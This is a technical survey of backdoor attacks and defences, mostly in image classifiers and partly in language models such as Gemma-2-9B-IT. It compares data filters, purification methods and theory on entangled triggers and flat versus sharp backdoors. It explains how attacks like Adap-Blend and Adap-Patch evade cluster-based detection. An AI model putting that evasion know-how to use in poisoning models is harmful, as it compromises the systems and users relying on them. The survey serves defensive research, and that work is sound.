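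A trigger that looks like the target class to a person is not necessarily entangled with that class's features. Xu and colleagues pasted a tiny picture of a car onto training images in a clean-label version of their supply-chain attack. The ASR was 74.64% when the target class was cars and 94.42% when it was aeroplanes. Fine-tuning with FT-SAM cut these figures to 9.38% and 31.37%. The backdoor was therefore weaker and easier to remove when the trigger was a picture of the target class. Xu and colleagues think that a single picture represents its class poorly. The usual difficulty with clean-label attacks may also contribute, because a network that already recognises the car in a training image gains little by learning the pasted one.

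Pruning a backdoor lowers clean accuracy when the same neurons serve both the trigger and normal classification. An evaluator who knows the trigger can test for this by deleting the neurons that respond to it most, then measuring clean accuracy and ASR. If accuracy stays high while the ASR falls sharply, the backdoor had its own neurons. Xu and colleagues found this for ten earlier attacks but not for Grond. Neurons can be shared even when the trigger doesn't resemble the class. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied clean-label backdoors in language models and found that, even when the trigger was just a rare word, the backdoor relied heavily on internal features that were also active on ordinary text.

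### Why poisoned examples form clusters

An image classifier consists of a feature extractor φ, which converts an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer, which converts those numbers into a class. In a dirty-label attack, most training images labelled "bird" show birds, and a few show ships or cars with the trigger. After training, the values of φ for these two groups usually form separate clusters, while every other class forms only one. Many dataset filters rely on this separation, which is called latent separability.

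The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset, deletes any suspicious cluster, and trains a new network on the rest. Four filters appear in most comparisons:

- Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the representations of a class vary most, and removes the examples that lie furthest out along it.
- Activation Clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned if the split is clear enough.
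- SCAn uses a statistical test to decide whether one group or two describes a class better.
- SPECTRE estimates how the clean examples vary, using statistics that a few poisoned examples cannot distort much, and rescales the representations so that outliers become more visible.

Qi and colleagues give two explanations for the clusters. One is that the trigger produces a dominant signal. To classify a triggered ship as a bird, the network must learn a response to the trigger strong enough to outweigh all the evidence of a ship. Only poisoned examples produce that response, and it separates them from the genuine birds.

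The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule, "if the pattern is present, answer bird", which has nothing to do with wings or feathers. The network in effect learns two unrelated tasks, so training doesn't require it to represent a triggered ship and a real bird in the same way, even though both have the same label. The two explanations are compatible. Qi and colleagues present them as intuitions behind their attack and did not test them separately.

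### How Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch suppress the clusters

Both attacks need only poisoned data. The attacker adds a trigger to some images but gives the false label to only part of them. For an image with true class y and a target class t, the label becomes

$$\text{label}=\begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta,\\ y & \text{with probability } \eta. \end{cases}$$

Qi and colleagues call the triggered images with the false label payload samples, and the ones that keep their true label regularisation samples. A network with a dominant trigger signal would get a triggered ship labelled "ship" wrong, so training on such images discourages that signal. These images also break the shortcut rule, because the trigger alone no longer determines the label. To fit both groups, the network has to combine the trigger with the other content of the image, which mixes the two in its representation.

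The regularisation samples also weaken the backdoor. The attackers compensate by using weaker triggers in the training data than at test time. Adap-Blend divides its pattern into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each training image, more faintly than at test time. Adap-Patch gives each training image one of four faint patches, then uses two solid ones together at test time. A test image therefore contains more of the trigger than any image that trained the network to ignore it. Varying the trigger also scatters the poisoned examples, so they are less likely to form a tight cluster.

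Qi and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, 0.3% of the training set, and averaged three runs. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of payload samples that the filter removed, and the second is the ASR after retraining:

| Filter | BadNets | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 99.9 | – / 89.0 | – / 76.5 | – / 97.5 |
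| Spectral Signatures | 98.0 / 1.3 | 53.8 / 58.6 | 13.3 / 62.0 | 10.0 / 93.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 100.0 / 1.1 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 76.0 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 87.8 | 0.0 / 78.2 | 0.0 / 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 5.7 | 6.9 / 69.0 | 0.0 / 94.8 |

SPECTRE gives the most informative comparison, because the ordinary Blend attack already evaded Activation Clustering and SCAn. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the payload samples from all six older attacks in the study, but almost none from the two new ones, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are more distinct, was between 0.26 and 0.47 for the older attacks, 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch.

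Neither part of the design works well alone. When Qi and colleagues left out the regularisation samples, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of Adap-Blend's payload and the ASR after retraining fell to 9.1%. When they left out the weaker, varied triggers, the ASR was only 52.1% even without a defence. SPECTRE also removed 84% of the poisoned examples when ordinary Blend poisoned only 50 images, so poisoning fewer images is not a substitute for the design.

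Hiding the payload samples also weakens the attack. With 150 payload samples throughout, increasing the number of regularisation samples from zero to 450 lowered Adap-Blend's undefended ASR from 89.0% to 56.5%. SPECTRE found none of the payload samples when there were 200 or more regularisation samples.

The overlap is only partial, and it depends on keeping the payload small. Qi and colleagues, who knew which examples were poisoned, looked for the best linear boundary between those and the clean ones. The two groups still differed, though much less than in the older attacks. With around 1,000 payload samples, the filters began to work again, because the trigger had become so common that the network learned a strong response to it despite the regularisation samples.

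### Hidden does not mean hard to remove

Purification only has to change the model and, unlike a filter, doesn't need to find the poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues tested Adap-Blend against purification with 5% of the training set poisoned. Feature shift tuning (FST) lowered its attack success rate (ASR) from 99.67% to 1.19%, and FT-SAM lowered it to 22.4%.

At 5%, however, the attack uses about 2,500 poisoned images, far more than the 1,000 at which the hiding had begun to fail for Qi and colleagues. The backdoor that Xu and colleagues removed may no longer have been well hidden. Min and colleagues ran a closer test, with the original payload of 0.3%. The table gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for both studies on CIFAR-10:

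| Defence | Adap-Blend, 5% poisoned | Adap-Blend, 0.3% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.74 / 99.67 | 94.86 / 83.03 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.42 / 98.73 | not tested |
| Fine-Pruning | 92.06 / 95.50 | not tested |
| CLP | 92.49 / 99.62 | not tested |
| ANP | 86.48 / 67.73 | 92.89 / 3.85 |
| I-BAU | 85.38 / 37.31 | 91.95 / 15.49 |
| FT-SAM | 91.23 / 22.40 | 93.61 / 42.25* |
| FST | 90.91 / 1.19 | 94.35 / 1.37 |

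\* A simplified version, because the original code was not yet public.

FST works at both poisoning rates, so its success does not depend on the excess of poisoned images. Plain fine-tuning and most pruning did very little in the tests by Xu and colleagues, so whether Adap-Blend survives depends on the defence. The ANP results are hard to compare because Min and colleagues gave the defences twice as much clean data and chose ANP's pruning threshold to get a low ASR at acceptable accuracy, whereas Xu and colleagues used default settings.

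Min and colleagues developed FST after finding that fine-tuning fails when few images are poisoned and the features overlap. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning barely shifts the features. To check, they compared several ways of tuning CIFAR-10 models, using four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. The average ASR was 89.94% before tuning, 90.91% after retraining only the final layer, and 74.36% after plain fine-tuning of the whole network.

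They then replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it, and retrained the layers below it. The average ASR fell to 15.11%, though clean accuracy dropped by almost three points. Because the final layer was fixed at new values, the rest of the network had to produce different features to classify the clean images correctly. Retraining the final layer alone had no such effect on the ASR, which is good evidence that moving the features removes the backdoor.

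FST produces the same shift at a lower cost in accuracy. It starts with a random final layer w, then trains the whole network on clean images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. With L the classification loss, θ the weights of the feature extractor and $w_{\text{old}}$ the final layer of the suspect model, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(w^{\top}\phi_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\langle w,\,w_{\text{old}}\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w_{\text{old}}\|_2.$$

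The first term keeps the model accurate. The second penalises a new final layer for pointing in the same direction as the old one, with weight α. Without the constraint, the optimiser could decrease the second term without limit just by making w larger.

The defender can't move the backdoor features directly, because observing them requires the trigger. Min and colleagues therefore use the old final layer as a stand-in, since it contains the directions that the network associated with each class, including the one the backdoor exploits. As the final layer moves away from those directions, training on clean bird pictures moves the bird features with it. The clean data contains no triggered ships, so nothing trains their features to move the same way. In plots of the representation, Adap-Blend's triggered images overlapped with the target class before FST and formed a separate group afterwards.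 The overlap was therefore specific to one set of weights, and the defender could undo it without seeing the trigger.

FST also kept the ASR low when Min and colleagues strengthened the hiding. When they increased Adap-Patch's regularisation samples from 150 to 450, the ASR after FST rose from 0.28% to 5.42%. That might mean greater overlap makes removal slightly harder, but Adap-Blend's ASR stayed below 1.4% in a similar test. On GTSRB, FST reduced Adap-Blend's ASR from 92.43% to 0.68%. Min and colleagues also built two attacks that explicitly pull triggered and clean representations together during training, which requires control of the training process. After FST, both had an ASR below 1% at every poisoning rate they tried.

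None of these attacks was designed to evade FST. Qi and colleagues designed theirs to defeat cluster-based filters, and an attacker who knew about FST might try to make the backdoor keep working as the features shift. FST also requires some clean data, though 50 images were enough on CIFAR-10. On a VGG network, whose classifier has several linear layers, changing only the last one failed, so Min and colleagues had to apply the penalty to all of them. The average ASR was still 6.18%, compared with 0.52% on the usual ResNet-18.

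### Triggers that are not easier to learn

The shortcut explanation assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the normal features. Several filters rely on this assumption, including those that look for examples whose loss falls unusually fast. Hou and colleagues show that whether the trigger is easier to learn depends on the labels the attacker assigns, even with the same trigger.

One comparison covers three versions of BadNets and of WaNet, an attack that warps each image slightly. In the usual all-to-one version, every triggered image gets the same target label. In the all-to-all version, each class has its own target, usually the next class in the list, so triggered images of class 3 get the label 4. The untargeted version gives each triggered image a random label, and the attacker only wants the model to be wrong.

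During the first ten epochs, or passes through the training data, the ASR of the all-to-one attacks rose rapidly towards 100%. In the other versions it stayed below clean accuracy, and in the untargeted ones it was close to zero. The all-to-all result makes sense because the patch alone doesn't determine the output, and the network has to identify an image as class 3 before it can output 4. An all-to-all attack can therefore make the backdoor share features with normal classification, even when the trigger is as simple as a white square.

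The same change defeats many filters. Activation Clustering caught 99.54% of the poisoned examples in all-to-one BadNets but only 0.04% in the all-to-all version. When Hou and colleagues plotted the representations layer by layer, the all-to-all examples separated from the clean ones in the early and middle layers. The separation had faded in the deep layers, which are the ones Activation Clustering uses.

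FLARE therefore filters the dataset using all the hidden layers. It trains a network on the suspect dataset and passes every training image through it. Each layer produces many feature maps, each recording where in the image one convolutional filter responds. FLARE puts the maps on a common scale, takes the most unusual value from each, and joins these values into one long description of the image. It then compresses the descriptions and looks for two clusters across the whole dataset rather than within each class.

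The deepest layers cause a problem because they are good at telling classes apart, and clean images would break up into ships, birds and so on. FLARE removes layers from the end until the clean images hold together as one group. To decide which of the two resulting clusters is poisoned, it raises the density λ that a group must have to count as a cluster. If a cluster C first appears at density $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ and breaks up after $\lambda_{\text{end}}$, its stability is

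$$\kappa_C=\lambda_{\text{end}}-\lambda_{\text{start}}.$$

Poisoned images share a trigger, so they should stay together as the threshold rises. FLARE therefore removes the more stable cluster. Hou and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against 22 combinations of attack and labelling, with 10% of the training set poisoned. FLARE caught over 95% of the poisoned images in 21 combinations and 80.52% in the other, which was untargeted WaNet. It wrongly removed at most 0.27% of the clean images.

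FLARE also caught 92.10% of Adap-Patch's poisoned images, with 1.05% false positives, but this doesn't show that it can defeat the attack as Qi and colleagues designed it. The test used a poisoning rate of 10%, or about 5,000 poisoned images, and Adap-Patch should already be unable to hide them at that rate. The 7.9% that FLARE missed would be about 395 images, more than twice the payload that gave Adap-Patch a 97.5% ASR in the original study. Hou and colleagues report no ASR for this attack after filtering.

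Xu and colleagues' tests of another filter, CT, show that its accuracy can depend heavily on the poisoning rate. CT trains a network on the suspect data together with randomly labelled clean images. These labels disrupt what the network learns about normal features, so the examples whose given labels it still predicts are probably the ones with a trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, CT caught 494 of Adap-Patch's 500 poisoned images. At 0.3%, it caught 86 of 150 and wrongly flagged 3,825 clean images.

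### Shared features in language models

Zeng, Niu and colleagues measured sharing inside the network more directly, in language models that classify text. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a model's internal activity as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is easier to interpret than a neuron and has a measurable effect on the model's answer.

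They compared four conditions: a clean or poisoned model, given a clean or triggered input. In each, they calculated the margin g, the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the correct label. With the first subscript for the model (C for clean, P for poisoned) and the second for the input (C for clean, T for triggered), the part of the change that needs both the poisoned model and the trigger is

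$$I=(g_{PT}-g_{PC})-(g_{CT}-g_{CC}).$$

In dirty-label attacks on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, this interaction accounted for at least 86.6% of the total change. When the trigger was a natural phrase, for example, the margin rose by 18.7. The interaction contributed 18.2 of that, the trigger contributed 0.5 in the clean model, and the poisoned weights contributed almost nothing on clean text. The trigger therefore barely resembled the target class. The clean model does not depend on the attacker's labels, so the same trigger should be an equally weak class feature in a clean-label attack.

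The researchers then selected the 60 features whose contribution to the margin changed most, and sorted them by their activity in the four conditions:

- Interaction features are strongly active only when the poisoned model receives a triggered input.
- Suppressed features are normally active but go quiet when the backdoor operates.
- Weight-modified features are more active throughout the poisoned model, with or without the trigger.
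- Mixed features fit none of these patterns. A typical one is active on normal inputs and becomes more active when the backdoor operates.

The counts are for Gemma on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. The trigger was a rare word, a natural phrase or a style of sentence:

| Attack and trigger | Interaction | Suppressed | Mixed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, word | 35 | 14 | 10 | 1 |
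| Dirty-label, phrase | 27 | 19 | 9 | 5 |
| Dirty-label, style | 29 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Clean-label, word | 10 | 6 | 26 | 18 |
| Clean-label, phrase | 12 | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Clean-label, style | 16 | 13 | 23 | 8 |

The difference between dirty-label and clean-label attacks is large and appears with all three triggers. However, interaction features are a majority in only one of the dirty-label attacks, and mixed features are never a majority in the clean-label ones, so Zeng, Niu and colleagues go too far in describing these leading types as dominant. "Mixed" is also the default category, so some of those features may have been put there because they missed a threshold. One example in the paper nearly doubles its activity when the backdoor operates, and the rule for an interaction feature requires slightly more than a doubling.

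The researchers use this difference to explain why defences for language models tend to work on only one kind of attack. In their tests, BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average ASR of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. RepGuard showed the opposite pattern, with an ASR of 30.6% on clean-label attacks and 91.7% on dirty-label ones. BEEAR and CRoW target a concentrated, separable backdoor, which fits the interaction features, while RepGuard reshapes the model's internal representations more broadly.

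This explanation is plausible, but four defences that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The data are also inconsistent. The comparison is supposed to be for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but on two of the three datasets its undefended ASRs are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for Gemma.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the features matter. While the poisoned model was running, the researchers reset suspicious features to their values in a clean model. This reduced the ASR to 15.4% or less in every test, across three models, three datasets and both kinds of attack, which confirms that a backdoor works through features that a defender can find. However, the researchers chose these features by looking for unusual activity, without using the four types, so the result doesn't test whether mixed features are harder to remove. They also report the best ASR that each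 version achieved with little loss of accuracy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make that choice.

In most of these tests, the model chose among a few labels, and the researchers have not tried larger models, open-ended writing or several triggers at once. They also warn that an attacker who knows about the method could spread a backdoor over less prominent features or entangle it more deeply with normal ones.

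## Whether removing an entangled trigger must cost accuracy

Feature shift tuning (FST) removed the Adap-Blend backdoor while lowering clean accuracy by about half a percentage point, but Adap-Blend's trigger has no connection to the target class. Narcissus computes its trigger from images of the target class, and Zeng and colleagues argue that any attempt to remove the backdoor would therefore "inevitably hurt the model accuracy first".

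### The argument and the observation behind it

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The trigger consists of robust features of the target class, meaning features that most pictures of the class share.
- The model needs those features to recognise clean pictures of birds.
- Removing the response to the trigger therefore removes the response to the features, so accuracy falls before the attack success rate (ASR) does.

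I-BAU's search for damaging perturbations began to produce recognisable objects while the Narcissus trigger still worked. Zeng and colleagues conclude from this that the trigger is as persistent as the natural features. With an ordinary backdoor, the search should find something like the trigger early, because few other changes of that size do as much damage.

The search could also have missed the trigger. I-BAU only approximates the most damaging perturbation, and if it finds one that alters natural features instead, it trains the model to ignore features that are useful for classification. Accuracy would then fall regardless of which features made up the trigger.

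Removing the trigger could damage features of the target class, so accuracy on that class is the best measure of the damage. In the purification tests, Zeng and colleagues report target-class accuracy only for Fine-Pruning, which lowered it from 93.44% to between 92.2% and 93.0%. But the ASR stayed above 90%, so Fine-Pruning removed too little of the backdoor to show how full removal would affect that accuracy.

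### A linear example

Suppose a classifier scores an image x as w·x, and a high score means "bird". Let u be the direction that separates birds from other images and v the direction of the trigger, both of length 1. A clean classifier has weights w = u, and poisoning adds some weight b along the trigger, giving w = u + bv. To remove all response to the trigger, the defender subtracts the part of w that lies along v:

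$$w' = w-(w\cdot v)\,v = u-(u\cdot v)\,v.$$

The b cancels out, so the result is the same however strongly the classifier learned the backdoor. The class margin, measured as the score of an image one unit along u, was 1 for the clean classifier and is now

$$u\cdot w' = 1-(u\cdot v)^2.$$

Removing a trigger reduces the margin by 1% when the overlap u·v is 0.1, and by 64% when it is 0.8. Ordinary triggers should have a small overlap. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), earlier work identified orthogonal gradients for the backdoor and the normal task as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. In a linear model, that corresponds to an overlap of zero.

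A smaller margin doesn't always mean lower accuracy. For two classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, means μ and −μ and a shared covariance C, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, give the accuracy of a linear classifier as

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top C\,w}}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Removing v reduces the signal on top of the fraction but also the noise underneath. If the noise is equal in every direction, an overlap of 0.8 multiplies the fraction by 0.6. A classifier with 95% accuracy then drops to about 84%. If the fraction was 4 to begin with, accuracy drops only from 99.997% to 99.2%.

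The main objection to the claim that removing an entangled trigger must reduce accuracy is that networks have redundant features. A picture of a bird may show wings, feathers, a beak and sky, and a network that loses part of one cue can still classify the picture correctly. Fine-tuning can also increase the weight on the remaining cues. Accuracy falls mainly on images that were already close to the decision boundary.

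"Removing the trigger" is also ambiguous. The defender could subtract only bv, the part that the poison added. This restores the clean classifier with no loss of accuracy, but the clean classifier still responds to the trigger with strength u·v. Removing that response too loses little accuracy if the overlap is small. The loss is largest when the overlap is strong enough for the trigger to change the clean classifier's predictions, but in that case the trigger is more a universal adversarial perturbation than a backdoor.

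Zeng and colleagues' figures fit this, since their CIFAR-10 model trained on unpoisoned data was slightly more accurate than the poisoned one. If Narcissus is a true backdoor, the unpoisoned model's weights combine full accuracy with a low ASR. A defender with a few hundred clean images may still be unable to find such weights.

A defender who has the training data can delete the poisoned images and retrain, but deleting too much data can also reduce accuracy. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested dataset filters on four clean-label backdoor attacks, including Narcissus. Only one rival filter achieved a much lower ASR than their own, and it discarded so much data that accuracy fell below 50%. That loss came from missing training images, so it doesn't show whether the trigger shared features with the class.

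### What removal has cost in practice

Xu and colleagues tested nine purification methods on a CIFAR-10 model with a Narcissus backdoor. Two of them have not come up in detail before. RNP makes the model unlearn clean images and then recover, which exposes neurons that the normal task doesn't use. BTI-DBF(U) fine-tunes the model on the triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs. The last column is the average loss of accuracy when the same defence faced the 11 other existing attacks in the study. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

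| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy lost | Average lost, other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.58 | 99.64 | – | – |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.49 | 96.54 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| CLP | 93.19 | 97.82 | 0.39 | 2.09 |
| RNP | 91.10 | 94.59 | 2.48 | 3.91 |
| ANP | 89.76 | 49.18 | 3.82 | 1.70 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.70 | 92.91 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 90.94 | 98.11 | 2.64 | 3.43 |
| FST | 90.06 | 54.22 | 3.52 | 2.02 |
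| I-BAU | 91.48 | 51.74 | 2.10 | 4.39 |
| FT-SAM | 91.76 | 23.98 | 1.82 | 1.77 |

FT-SAM cut the attack success rate by about three quarters and lowered accuracy by 1.82 points. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.88 points but barely affected the trigger. Most of FT-SAM's accuracy loss therefore looks like the usual effect of fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the loss was no larger than usual for Narcissus.

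The I-BAU result weakens the original observation. I-BAU reduced the accuracy of models attacked with Narcissus by less than half its average reduction for the other attacks, and only the BadNets models lost less. Its tendency to damage models is therefore not specific to triggers made of class features.

The results for ANP and FST best support Zeng and colleagues. Both defences reduced accuracy about twice as much on Narcissus as on the other attacks, and both left around half of the ASR. One would expect this if they could not affect the trigger without also affecting features the model uses. But this happened with only two of the four defences that substantially lowered the ASR, so it may depend on how a defence chooses what to change.

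Arazzi and Nocera (2026) argue instead, in *LoRA as Oracle*, that a short period of fine-tuning on clean data will suppress a trigger covering the whole image, because the trigger shares many features with clean inputs. The 92.91% ASR after plain fine-tuning doesn't support this for Narcissus. In the linear example, training on clean birds pushes the weights towards u, which lies partly along v, so it can maintain some response to the trigger. Overlap ensures that clean data affects the weights behind the trigger, but the effect can be to suppress the response or to maintain it.

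The clearest counterexample is a different trigger made from class features. Xu and colleagues' attack, Grond, uses a universal perturbation calculated towards the target class, which they suggest exploits class features as Narcissus does. They also tested Grond without the step that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. On an InceptionNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM then reduced the ASR from 96.81% to 2.37%, while accuracy fell from 87.81% to 87.06%. With the spreading step, the ASR after FT-SAM was 92.02%. Both versions used the same kind of trigger, so its class features cannot explain why FT-SAM removed only one of the backdoors.

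Narcissus resisted FT-SAM better on the other two datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent:

| Defence | ImageNet200 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.73 / 81.28 | 95.60 / 97.18 |
| FT-SAM | 80.00 / 83.37 | 93.61 / 54.55 |
| I-BAU | 77.03 / 56.19 | 92.87 / 80.74 |
| CLP | 80.99 / 86.37 | 93.99 / 97.60 |

On ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, FT-SAM's default settings reduced accuracy to 46.5%, so Xu and colleagues shortened its training. The shorter version still reduced the ASR of BadNets, Blend and three other attacks to below 3%, but AdvDoor, which uses the same trigger as Grond, kept an ASR of 98.90%. Triggers calculated from class features seem harder for FT-SAM to remove on this dataset, although SSDT, a supply-chain attack that varies its trigger between images, also kept an ASR of 76%.

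A trigger that survives a defence may still be removable without much loss of accuracy. FT-SAM lowered accuracy on ImageNet200 by 1.73 points and left the trigger working, so this result doesn't show how much a successful removal would reduce accuracy. To find out, one would have to strengthen the defence until the trigger stopped working, and track accuracy along the way.

These tests also used a very different version of Narcissus. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or half of the bird pictures, while Zeng and colleagues poisoned 0.05%. A clean-label attack cannot reach 5% on ImageNet200, where each class makes up 0.5% of the data, and Xu and colleagues give no separate rate for Narcissus there. Xu and colleagues also kept the trigger at its training strength at test time, whereas Zeng and colleagues tripled it. A stronger test trigger might have restored some of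 the ASR that FT-SAM removed. Lower poisoning rates may also make removal harder, since Min and colleagues found that Blend's features became more entangled when the attacker poisoned fewer images.

Xu and colleagues also report only overall accuracy. Birds are a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so an overall loss of 1.82 points could be a loss of about 18 points on birds if no other class lost accuracy. The results are enough to reject the claim that accuracy must always fall first, but they do not show that FT-SAM would remove the original backdoor made with 25 images with little loss of accuracy.

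### When a stronger trigger leaves a weaker backdoor

The difference in poisoning rate also matters because the number of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger in them both affect how strongly a model learns the trigger, and increasing either can backfire. Flynn and colleagues worked this out for the two Gaussian classes described above. The attacker takes negative examples making up a share φ of the training set, adds the trigger αv to each, and labels them positive. The victim trains a linear classifier with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. The analysis applies when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples.

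At test time, the trigger has a fixed strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$. With σ as the spread of the classifier's scores, the attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,(w\cdot v)-w\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The backdoor's strength is therefore w·v, the weight that the classifier has learned to put on the trigger. For the squared loss, and a trigger that has no overlap with the class mean, its average value is approximately

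$$w\cdot v\approx\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where A, B and C are positive and do not depend on α. As the training trigger gets stronger, the learned weight rises to a peak at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. A faint trigger has little influence on training. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples easy to classify with only a small weight on v, so training has no reason to increase that weight further. The fixed test trigger then has only this small weight to work with.

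Flynn and colleagues proved that a peak also exists for other losses, including the logistic loss. They also observed one in a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 aeroplanes from cars. For this experiment, they used a two-by-two corner patch and 5% poisoning, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

The result depends on the test trigger staying fixed, as when an attacker can only use a sticker of a certain size. If the attacker used the same strength in training and at test time, the trigger would add α(w·v) = Aα²/(B + Cα²) to the score, an amount that keeps increasing with α. Narcissus gives the attacker a further advantage by using a faint trigger in training and a stronger one at test time.

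C grows almost in proportion to the poisoning rate φ, so raising φ from 0.05% to 5% moves the peak to a trigger about ten times weaker. A trigger too weak for the best effect at 0.05% could therefore be too strong at 5%. The theory assumes false labels and a trigger unrelated to the class, and Narcissus has neither, so this is only a reason for caution when comparing the two Narcissus studies.

For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues also give formulas that allow overlap. If the noise is equal in all directions and α becomes very large, w·v goes to zero, and the remaining class signal depends on ‖μ‖²(1 − (u·v)²), the same factor as in the linear example. Extremely strong poison in effect trains the classifier to ignore the trigger direction, along with any class information it carries. However, the squared loss penalises scores for being too high as well as too low, unlike the losses normally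 used to train image classifiers, so there is less reason to expect this behaviour from networks trained with those losses.

Without overlap, the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least. This agrees with the reasoning behind Checkerboard, whose pattern rarely occurs in photographs. Removing such a trigger can leave accuracy almost unchanged, even when the trigger is highly effective.

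### Which premise fails

The premise that the model *needs* the features in the trigger is weak. A model may well use them, but FT-SAM removed most of the response to Narcissus, and nearly all of the response to the similar Grond trigger, with little loss of overall accuracy. The premise that the trigger consists of class features is safer, because the optimisation is designed to find them. We can't tell how much those features matter to a clean model without reliably measuring how the trigger affects one.

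The argument still holds if a clean model responds strongly to the trigger and the defender wants to remove that response too. That means making the model robust to an adversarial perturbation, which can lower accuracy even if nobody has poisoned the data. The argument is also more plausible for classifiers with few redundant features or with many images near the decision boundary. Tiny-ImageNet is a good dataset for testing this, since the clean model in the Narcissus study had only 64.82% accuracy on it.

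A weaker version of the claim applies to particular defences. A defence that changes whole neurons or shifts all the features may be unable to separate the trigger from the class, even if some other set of weights would separate them. The ANP and FST results are consistent with this, and a defender limited to those methods would face a trade-off between removing the trigger and keeping accuracy.

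## What a flat or sharp backdoor is

A backdoor may survive purification because of shared features, or because the weights can move far before it stops working. Researchers call a backdoor sharp if a small movement of the weights breaks it, and flat if it keeps working over a wide region of weights. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance, so it has a good chance of removing a sharp backdoor but may not remove a flat one.

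### Two definitions of sharpness

Let θ stand for all the weights of a model, written as one long list of numbers, and L(θ) for a loss. One definition of sharpness is the largest rise in the loss within a ball of radius ρ around the weights:

$$S_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)-L(\theta).$$

The other definition uses the Hessian, the matrix H of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature in one direction, and the top eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for a small movement ε

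$$L(\theta+\epsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\epsilon^\top H\epsilon, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad S_\rho(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\rho^2.$$

The two definitions agree at a minimum if ρ is small. Away from a minimum they can differ, because the loss also rises along its gradient, which the Hessian does not include.

ResNet-18, the usual network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 100 trillion entries. Researchers therefore estimate $\lambda_{\max}$ by power iteration, the method used in *Angel or Demon* (2026), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning. They take a random direction v, calculate Hv without writing out H, rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. Each multiplication stretches v most along the most curved direction, so v turns towards that direction and $v^\top Hv$ approaches $\lambda_{\max}$. Many papers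 also give the trace of H, the sum of its eigenvalues. Dividing the trace by the number of weights gives the average curvature over all directions.

### Naming the loss

It means little to call a backdoored model sharp without naming the loss. At least three are in use:

- The clean loss is the loss on clean images with their true labels.
- The triggered loss is the loss on triggered images with the attacker's target label. It is low while the backdoor works.
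- The mixed loss is the loss on the poisoned training set, which is what training minimises.

If a share p of the training set is poisoned, the Hessian of the mixed loss is (1 − p) times the clean Hessian plus p times the triggered Hessian. A curvature of 100 in the triggered loss adds 10 to the mixed loss's curvature at a poisoning rate of 10%, but only 0.05 at the 0.05% rate Narcissus used on CIFAR-10. The mixed loss can therefore be flat where the triggered loss is sharp. Whether the backdoor survives a given change in the weights depends on the triggered loss, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the clean loss.

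### Why fine-tuning removes a sharp backdoor

Suppose the triggered loss starts at 0.01 on every triggered image, which means that the model gives the target class a probability of 99%. Fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance d in a direction where the triggered loss has curvature λ. The loss rises by ½λd². For d = 0.2:

| Curvature λ | Rise in the triggered loss | Probability of the target class afterwards |
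|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 97% |

With λ = 100, the model will usually predict another class, most likely the true one, and the ASR collapses. With λ = 1, the backdoor works almost as well as before. Fine-tuning would have to move the weights by 2.0, ten times as far, to do the same damage to the flat backdoor, and that might reduce clean accuracy.

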